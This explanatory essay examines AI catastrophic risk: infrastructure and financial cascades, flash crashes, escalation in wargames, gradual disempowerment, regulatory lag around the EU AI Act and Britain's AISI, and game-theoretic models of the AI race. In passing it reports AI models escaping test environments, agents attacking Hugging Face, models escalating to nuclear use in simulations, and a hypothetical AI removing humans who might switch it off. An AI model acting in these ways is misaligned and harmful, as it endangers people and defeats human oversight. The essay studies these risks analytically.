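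AI had no known part in the blackout, but the data centres that AI runs on can start a similar chain of failures. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia caused brief dips in voltage. Protective systems at about 60 data centres worked as designed and switched them to their own backup power at almost the same moment. This removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, and its operators had to act quickly to keep it stable.

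Deliberate attacks could be worse than accidents, because an attacker can pick the targets whose failure will spread furthest and hit several at once. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI-assisted attacks on critical national infrastructure are possible within two years. Operators can also use AI to spot faults earlier and reroute power or data around them, which would lower R. Nobody has published an estimate good enough to show which effect is larger.

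### Reactions faster than people can follow

On 6 May 2010 an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, together worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US regulators who investigated, the program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period the traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index was briefly down about 9 percent on the day.

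The flash crash ended when the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour. No program had malfunctioned, so testing each one alone would not have revealed the problem. The pause worked because all trades in the contract went through one exchange that had the power to stop them.

Two opposing armies have no such exchange between them. The defence analyst Paul Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated weapons start or widen by reacting to each other before commanders understand what is happening. This could happen only if armed forces let software act alone or gave officers too little time to check its advice, and if opposing systems interacted in ways that neither side had foreseen. Such interactions are plausible because rivals keep their weapons secret and can't test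 them together.

The nearest historical evidence comes from a case in which a person had time to assess the warning. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and correctly reported a false alarm. The case shows that automated warnings can be badly wrong and that human judgement can catch the mistake, though one success is little evidence of how often it would.

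No known war has begun through AI systems reacting to each other. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented countries, and all five tended to escalate, in a few cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and a model playing a game may not behave like one advising a general. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addresses the final decision, but a leader might still base that decision on an AI system's false report.

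AI could also make war more likely without controlling any weapons. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) suggest that a perceived race for AI could weaken international cooperation and increase the chance of a war between great powers. Such a war is their standard example of a "risk factor", something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself, because the countries involved might use or develop weapons of mass destruction. They deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so they identify ways AI could raise risk but don't show that its overall effect is harmful.

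### Finance as a test case

Finance is the best place to study these routes because it is highly connected, already automated and closely watched by central banks. The economists Jon Daníelsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) that AI could steady markets during small shocks but make severe crises faster and more intense. Financial firms usually pursue profit, but in a crisis they try to survive, and those that get out first lose least.

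A small calculation shows how AI might change such a moment. Suppose a fund in a troubled market gains $1 million if it and the others stay, loses $10 million if it stays and the others flee, and breaks even if it leaves. If p is the chance that the others flee, the expected gain from staying is (1 − p) − 10p million dollars, so the fund should stay if p is below 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Human managers will disagree about p, so a few leave early, prices slip and the others have some time to think. If the funds all rely on one model with the same data, they reach nearly the same estimate. If that estimate is 8 percent, they all stay, and the market looks calmer than it would with human managers. If bad news raises it to 10 percent, they all leave at once. A long calm would therefore be poor evidence that AI had made the market safer. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh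 and colleagues (2024) also warn that widespread adoption of AI could increase herding.

Bank runs have already sped up without AI agents. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and regulators closed it the next. Agents that moved their owners' savings at the first sign of trouble could make runs faster still. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, raised this concern in November 2026. The committee warned that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner wanted.

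The committee considers that firms still make limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, and a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority supports this. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that only 105 firms gave full responses and that the results do not describe the whole sector.

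Banks expect this to change. In a survey of 300 banking leaders reported by IT-Online, 10 percent said AI already made credit or risk decisions autonomously and at scale, and 76 percent expected it to within five years. About 42 percent had no defined "kill switch" for shutting down a model that crossed preset limits. Microsoft and the software company SAS, which both sell AI to banks, helped produce the research, so the forecasts deserve some suspicion. The lack of kill switches is more troubling, because it took an automatic pause in trading to end the flash crash.

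The Bank of England's November report also warned about frontier models, and cyber attacks remained high among its concerns. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, write that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for international testing of new models before and after release, with China taking part. Separately, the Bank concluded from recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services that financial firms should avoid depending on a single provider of critical software. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks that could spread across borders. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that in an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Bailey called on financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for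 disruption that hits many firms, or technology they share, at the same time.

AI could cause a financial crisis without any model malfunctioning if investors decided it would earn less than they had hoped. The companies that run the largest data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) puts their total financial exposure to AI above $4 trillion and describes fears about "circular" financing, in which suppliers support their own customers. If a chipmaker guarantees a $10 billion loan that a customer spends on its chips and the customer fails, the chipmaker could lose the $10 billion and future sales to that customer.

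The Future of Humanity Institute's examples of global catastrophes include one that causes $10 trillion of damage, so a financial crisis could qualify. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that the 2007–08 crisis may have cost the United States alone from several trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion in lost output. The crisis was not an existential catastrophe, since economies recovered.

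### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes something more sudden. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible removes humans because they might switch it off and because their atoms could become paper clips.

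For the decisive hypothesis to come true, an AI system would need harmful aims, enough ability to overpower human resistance, and the chance to act before anyone stopped it. Researchers have seen models pursue unintended aims and break out of test environments, but they have not seen a system that could defeat a determined effort by governments and companies to shut it down.

Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. The disruptions include misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use and economic instability, which people usually treat as social problems separate from existential risk. She compares the process to climate change, where each emission seems minor but together they may do irreversible damage.

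The comparison works only if the damage from AI lasts. Suppose AI does one unit of damage to society each year, and people repair half of the accumulated damage before the next unit arrives. The total never exceeds two units. If they repair only a tenth each year, it approaches ten units and passes five in the seventh year. If five units are enough to make the next big shock fatal, whether society survives depends on how fast people repair the damage.

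Researchers have documented many of the individual harms but have little evidence on how they add up, and some harms take much longer to repair than others. The persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months. By contrast, the theft of personal data cannot be undone, and an organisation that has lost the staff who could run it without computers may need years to train new ones. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis has the advantage of not requiring a superintelligence, but it is hard to test for now because she leaves the critical thresholds for other work to identify.

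### Gradual disempowerment

The accumulative story ends in collapse, but Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control of their future while everything appears to work. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on.

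If AI could do these jobs better and more cheaply, each institution would have less reason to do what people want. A company that kept human managers might lose to one that did not. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated industry could ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich governments already do. These changes would reinforce each other, since companies could use their growing wealth to turn laws and public opinion against attempts to reverse course. People might eventually be unable to secure even their basic needs, without any AI system having rebelled or seized power. Kulveit and colleagues regard that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

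This requires AI to replace people in most important roles, not just make them more productive. Human influence must also depend heavily on human labour, and the remaining protections, such as voting and property rights, must fail to make up for the loss of that labour. Property is a particularly serious obstacle to the argument because automated companies would still have human owners, who could direct them and whom governments could tax. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition limits what owners can ask for, and that laws protect people only while someone with power wants to enforce them. Even if ownership did preserve human control, very few people might hold it.

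So far there is evidence that people are delegating work to AI, but little evidence that this has disempowered them. At Tangerine, a Canadian digital bank, the head of credit risk says that AI drives more than 90 percent of decisions in areas such as retail credit, though people remain involved in high-risk lending. EconoTimes reports, citing Anthropic's data, that full automation rose from 27 to 39 percent of task-oriented conversations with Claude between January and August 2025. In these cases people chose to hand over the work and could presumably take it back. Stronger evidence of disempowerment would be an institution that tried to return important decisions to people and found that it couldn't afford to or no longer knew how.

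### Shock absorption and short records

Sceptics can point out that no AI incident has yet caused mass harm, and that connections help systems absorb shocks as well as spread them. Spain, for example, restarted its grid with electricity from France and Morocco. Worries about AI companies pushed major share indices down by 4 to 6 percent over three months, but the effect on other markets was limited, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The ECB says that banks have coped well with past shocks and remain well placed to absorb new ones.

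This evidence is real, but a system that withstands small shocks may not withstand large ones. Suppose ten banks each have $15 million to cover losses, and one of them loses $100 million. If the banks are separate, that bank fails. If they share the loss equally, each loses $10 million and they all survive. If the loss is $200 million instead, still only one bank fails when they are separate, but when they share the loss, each loses $20 million and all ten fail. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in 2015 that financial networks can behave this way more generally. Dense connections make them safer up to a certain size of shock and more fragile beyond it.

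The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too, because rare and correlated losses often don't show up in short records. The public has had capable chatbots for about four years. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe were constant, four years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above 53 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a chance above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

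Averages can mislead for the same reason. A $10 trillion disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year costs $100 billion a year on average, but nine decades out of ten would pass without it. During those decades, a nuisance that cost $1 billion every year would look like the bigger problem.

None of this shows that the risk is high. Near misses can tell us more about it because they are more common than catastrophes. If one near miss in 100 became a catastrophe, a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe would mean about one near miss a year. The chance of seeing none in five years would then be less than 1 percent. The ratio is invented, and working out the real one would require consistent reporting. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has said its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses. Investigators would still need to record whether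 several systems failed together, as well as how much damage they did. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did limited damage but involved about 700 agents, most running on the same model.

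## Why do laws and institutions respond more slowly than AI develops?

Rules on reporting near misses, like other legal protections, start to work only after legislators have passed them and agencies have hired people to enforce them, which often takes years. In a 2011 book, the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues called this the pacing problem. Marchant argued that it happens because legislators tend to write laws as if a technology will not change, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating those laws.

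Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, add that developers know more about their technology than regulators do and can pay higher salaries. They also note that industry groups often lobby to keep rules that benefit them. If AI speeds up other sciences, Clarke and Whittlestone expect governments to fall further behind in those fields too.

### The Collingridge dilemma

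David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to regulate a technology early. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A law based on that finding would not have addressed smog or congestion, and by the time those were obvious, people had built cities around the car.

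In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the early half of this dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, the company he runs, thought AI might eventually help people make biological weapons, but did not know exactly how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. Such rules would affect Anthropic, so he has an interest in their timing, but his account of what people didn't know in 2023 is plausible.

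Because forecasts are so unreliable, Collingridge advised choosing policies that are easy to reverse. Karnofsky (2024) makes a similar proposal for AI in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He thinks research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature. Companies should therefore adopt rough safety practices now and revise them often, much as they release and improve their products. He would judge these practices partly by how often companies revise them and whether companies eventually resolve the questions the practices leave open.

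This works if the first mistakes are small enough to recover from. It helps less with a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it, or with a model whose weights the public has already downloaded. Laws are also harder to revise than company policies, unless legislators include an expiry date or let a regulator update the details.

### One rule from warning to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act illustrates why regulating AI takes time. Among other things, it requires companies that make "high-risk" AI, such as software for screening job applicants, to control the quality of their data and design the software so that a person can oversee it.

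| Stage | What happened in the EU | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The European Commission appointed an expert group on AI | June 2018 |
| Evidence | The Commission published a policy paper and asked for comments | February 2020 |
| Drafting | The Commission proposed the Act | April 2021 |
| Adoption | The Act entered into force | August 2024 |
| Staffing | Deadline for member countries to name their regulators | August 2025 |
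| Enforcement | High-risk duties begin to apply | August 2026, later postponed to December 2027 |

Detection is slow because the people harmed often don't know that AI was involved. Rejected job applicants seldom learn how an employer sorted their applications. Amazon's engineers realised by 2015 that an experimental recruiting tool was marking down women's CVs, but the public learned of it only in 2018, when Reuters reported it.

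Officials then need evidence that the problem is common, and companies hold much of it. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on the company's research. White (2026) replied for the company a week later and declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, so the committee still can't examine that evidence. She accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.

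AI laws are hard to draft because their definitions have to cover systems that don't exist yet. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had almost nothing on general-purpose models. Legislators were still negotiating the law when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added rules for such models. A faster process might have produced a law without those rules.

The new rules presume that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Even a definition this precise can go out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, a model as capable as one at the threshold would need only a ninth as much computation, so the presumption would no longer cover it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, which should help, but it still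 has to notice that the threshold is out of date.

The EU's AI Act took 39 months to adopt because the European Parliament and the governments of 27 countries had to agree on a text. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, and the negotiations nearly failed.

Many countries then missed the deadline for naming the Act's regulators. Companies were also waiting for technical standards on how to comply, and the European standards bodies were late in producing them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun to apply. Companies that build high-risk AI into regulated products have until August 2028 to comply.

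The EU took about eight months to pass the postponement, compared with 39 for the Act itself. The postponement was a much smaller change, but the contrast suggests that the EU's procedures don't fully explain its pace. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, describe a wider political shift from safety to competition. The EU had withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for harm from AI, and the United States had dropped several of its own rules. When a government repeals an existing rule, it chooses to remove that protection, regardless of how fast the technology develops.

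### What the 16-month delay does not show

In the 16 months from August 2026 to December 2027, AI models' time horizon would grow 16-fold if it doubled every four months, or roughly fivefold if it doubled every seven. Regulators who start work in December 2027 may therefore face much more capable systems than they would have faced in August 2026.

This does not mean the law will be 16 times further behind. Checking hiring software for bias matters just as much when the software can do longer tasks, and the method may hardly change. A rule limiting access to particular tools could become outdated much faster if new models could do the same harm without those tools.

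The postponed duties mostly concern decisions about individual people, in areas such as hiring, credit and education, so the delay doesn't measure Europe's exposure to a global catastrophe. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. Its duties for general-purpose models, which are a more likely source of catastrophic risk than hiring software, have applied since August 2025. Some companies will also have prepared for the original deadline and may keep the safeguards they built.

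### Measuring the gap between capability and control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the wider problem as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences at time t. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them, G, widens.

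That last statement is true by definition, so it provides no evidence about the real world. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that without one G is only a conceptual shorthand. The choice of units can determine whether the gap widens or narrows. Suppose the best model's time horizon grows from 1 hour to 16, while control improves by 6 points on some scale. The gap widens by 9 points if each hour counts as one point of capability, but narrows by 2 if each doubling counts as one point, because capability then rises by only 4.

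Even with perfect measurements, knowing whether the gap between capability and control is rising or falling would not be enough to tell whether people are safe. If capability rises from 10 to 20 and control from 25 to 30, the gap (capability minus control) rises from −15 to −10, but control still exceeds capability. If capability rises from 30 to 40 and control from 20 to 30, the gap stays at 10, and the situation may have been unsafe from the start.

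Narrower measures would be more useful. One is the time from the start of a dangerous event until someone who can stop it finds out. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's own alarm went off eight days after the break-in began. Another is the share of new models that independent experts test before a company starts using them internally. Neither captures all of C_control, but people could check whether either one was improving.

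### A warning from AISI and a plan for the G20

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the British prime minister about this gap. According to The Straits Times, their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) states that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that, on the current course, AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. It adds that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

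AISI thinks that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress significantly as early as 2027. The average OpenAI researcher now manages AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day of work at the start of the year. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next models. Companies also increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments could learn about dangerous abilities late.

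The letter also gives reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power or data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures come from the developers' own estimates. Since AISI relied partly on data from Anthropic and OpenAI, its warning is not fully independent of those companies' claims about themselves. Still, a government body with three years of testing experience considers the danger serious enough to warn the prime minister.

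A United Nations panel concluded in July that AI is neither inherently good nor bad but needs better safeguards, according to *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026).

Burnham responded by proposing an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact". Under the compact, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

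Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree to this under Britain's presidency. The leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That is almost exactly a year after the letter, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act. AISI plans to publish proposed standards earlier, but Inc. Russia describes them as voluntary. G20 leaders normally work by consensus, and their declarations usually aren't legally binding. US President Donald Trump is an obvious obstacle. WSOC-TV reports that he has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

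Britain has been slow to legislate on the related problem of cyber security. In July 2024 the government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill still had not become law in November 2026, when hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions. Ministers then promised to add a commitment to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

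### Public institutes and their limits

Governments can create expert bodies faster than they can pass laws. Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan says the aim is to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", which would speed up the detection and evidence stages. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's work is becoming a blueprint for other governments, many of which lack the technical knowledge to police AI and rely on companies to regulate themselves.

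But an institute without legal powers depends on the companies' cooperation. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. After the Hugging Face incident, a letter from the House of Commons asked the government what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

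Money is another constraint, especially in the United States. In May 2024, the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* relayed a call from 25 leading experts for fast-acting oversight bodies with far more money. The experts noted that the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion, or 670 times as much. The FDA needs a larger budget because it oversees far more products, but Britain also spends much more than $10 million on the same kind of work as the institute.

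More than two years later, the American centre still gets $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). This is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which suggests AISI gets roughly $80 million a year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government has since promised AISI an additional £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* adds that the same budget includes £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

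The American centre also has problems that more money would not solve. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that this could let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

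A law could make the centre more secure. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in statute and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would still need to pass both chambers of Congress, and Congress normally has to provide authorised funding through a separate bill.

### How AI affects governments' ability to keep up

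AI can make governments slower by giving them more to do. Amodei expects it to produce many more candidate drugs, but American or European approval typically takes seven or eight years. Without reform, he thinks AI would overload the approval system. Emergencies also take officials away from longer-term work. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

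AI can also help with the extra work. Amodei suggests that AI simulations could eventually replace some slow laboratory tests, and that regulators should decide now what evidence they would need to accept the results. An agency could also use AI to compare a company's safety claims with its incident records, or to find conflicts between a draft rule and existing law.

Whether AI helps an agency keep up depends on how quickly the agency's workload grows. Suppose ten inspectors can each review 100 AI systems a year, and there are 1,000 systems to review. If AI doubles the inspectors' output but the number of systems triples, they can review only 2,000 of the 3,000, leaving a third unchecked.

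AI can't speed up every part of making a law. Suppose research and drafting take 20 months, and political negotiation and preparation for enforcement take another 40. If AI cut research and drafting to five months, the total would fall from 60 months to 45. Some of the remaining time is useful, because it lets people who will live under the rule object to it.

Governments that use AI for oversight may also come to depend on the companies they oversee. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits and access to models for Britain's new AI biosecurity programme. This could help scientists prepare for outbreaks much sooner, but it could also make ministers more reluctant to confront those companies, unless the programme can switch to other suppliers.

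### When rules have arrived quickly

Some rules have arrived much faster than the AI Act. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in June 1976, 16 months after the meeting. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties by the same length of time. NIH later relaxed its rules as scientists learned more about the danger, much as Collingridge would have advised.

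This was easier than regulating AI because few laboratories could do the experiments, commercial interest was only beginning, and NIH could withhold money from laboratories that broke the rules. The rules did not bind private companies that worked without NIH money, and private companies now build the most capable AI models. No disaster has happened since then, but the rules may not be the reason, because the experiments may have been fairly safe all along.

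Governments can also act quickly through laws they already have. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used European privacy law to block it. OpenAI made changes and restored the service about a month later. Existing laws work well for the harms they cover, but privacy law is of little use against an agent that breaks into a research cluster.

American states have passed laws on frontier AI faster than many people expected. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Amodei also cites laws that Anthropic supported in New York and Illinois. New York's takes effect in January 2027.

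SB 53 became law quickly partly because it requires less of developers. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. The law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A law can take effect before an accident and still be too weak to prevent it, although better reporting may help legislators write a stronger one.

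China has gone further, with its first rules on generative AI taking effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. They require many public services to pass a security assessment, and the authorities can make companies change or withdraw a service. Much of their purpose is political censorship, so other countries should be wary of copying them, but they show that a government can impose binding rules on AI quickly.

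These cases don't overturn the fifth premise, that governance lags, because binding rules didn't regularly arrive before the frontier AI capabilities they address. But they show that the lag can be months rather than years, and that its length depends heavily on what a government asks for and how much power it already has.

Even rules that are in place before an AI product is released could miss some of the danger. China's rules exempt AI that companies develop but don't offer to the public. A similar exemption elsewhere would have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the model.

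## Why do AI developers find it hard to slow down?

Where the law does not apply, safety depends on developers' voluntary restraint. The sixth premise is that competition prevents them from slowing down by choice, and many developers would agree. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow the race alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

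### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. If both take care, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 10 percent. If only one speeds up, its chance of winning rises to 80 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent. If both speed up, their chances of winning are even again, but the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. The table gives their expected payoffs, with A's first.

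| | B takes care | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 45, 45 | 16, 64 |
| A speeds up | 64, 16 | 35, 35 |

Each developer would rather they both took care than both sped up. But A gains 19 by speeding up whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs also leave out everyone else, who would suffer in the catastrophe without getting any of the prize.

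Several changes would remove the problem. A penalty of 20 for speeding up would make care the better choice for a developer, whatever its rival did. So would splitting the prize 60–40 between winner and loser. A developer that sped up alone would then expect 44.8, slightly less than the 45 it would expect if both were careful. A careful developer facing a fast rival would expect 35.2, slightly more than if it sped up too. Care would also be the better choice if speeding up alone raised the chance of winning only to 55 percent, because the advantage would not be worth the extra risk.

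*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recommends combining the first two remedies through legal liability and prize sharing. It models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Checking on rivals' research slows this race at first but can destabilise its last stage, when one developer might break away.

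Greater danger can also change the game. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 50 percent when one developer sped up and 70 percent when both did. If its rival were careful, developer A would get 40 by speeding up, less than the 45 it would get by staying careful. If its rival sped up, A would still do better by speeding up too, getting 15 instead of 10. In this game, called a stag hunt, each developer does best by matching the other, so two developers that trust each other can both stay careful without any penalty.

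*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, argues that the real race may already be a stag hunt. Let p be the chance that a new system causes a catastrophe, W the value of winning safely and D the cost of the catastrophe. If a developer's rival has stopped, building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative once p exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

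However, both sides have to see the game this way. A developer with the same values but a risk estimate of 5 percent would still expect to gain half of W by building alone, and its rivals would have to allow for that.

### Why knowing more about rivals can increase the danger

Developers can choose many levels of care, and they don't know exactly how strong their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models both features. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If its safety level is 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster.

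A team values its own success at 1 and disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at

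s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. So teams take less care when they have more rivals or hate them more, and more care when capability matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
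|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own | 33 percent | 19 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's | 42 percent | 23 percent | 67 percent |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because each then prepares for an average race. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a leader only 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) faces a 70 percent chance of disaster. Publishing every team's capability is usually riskier than letting each team know only its own, but it can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

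The model concerns information about how capable a rival is, so it does not show that AI companies should keep more secrets. Information about whether a rival is keeping a promise can make a race safer, because it provides the assurance that players in a stag hunt need to cooperate.

### More competitors and larger prizes

Competition between AI developers can increase risk, even though it usually helps customers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, more goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

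When more than a critical number of companies are competing, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 50. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a company that stays out still faces the risk of catastrophe, and its expected value is −40. The company would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, it would rather be the one that does.

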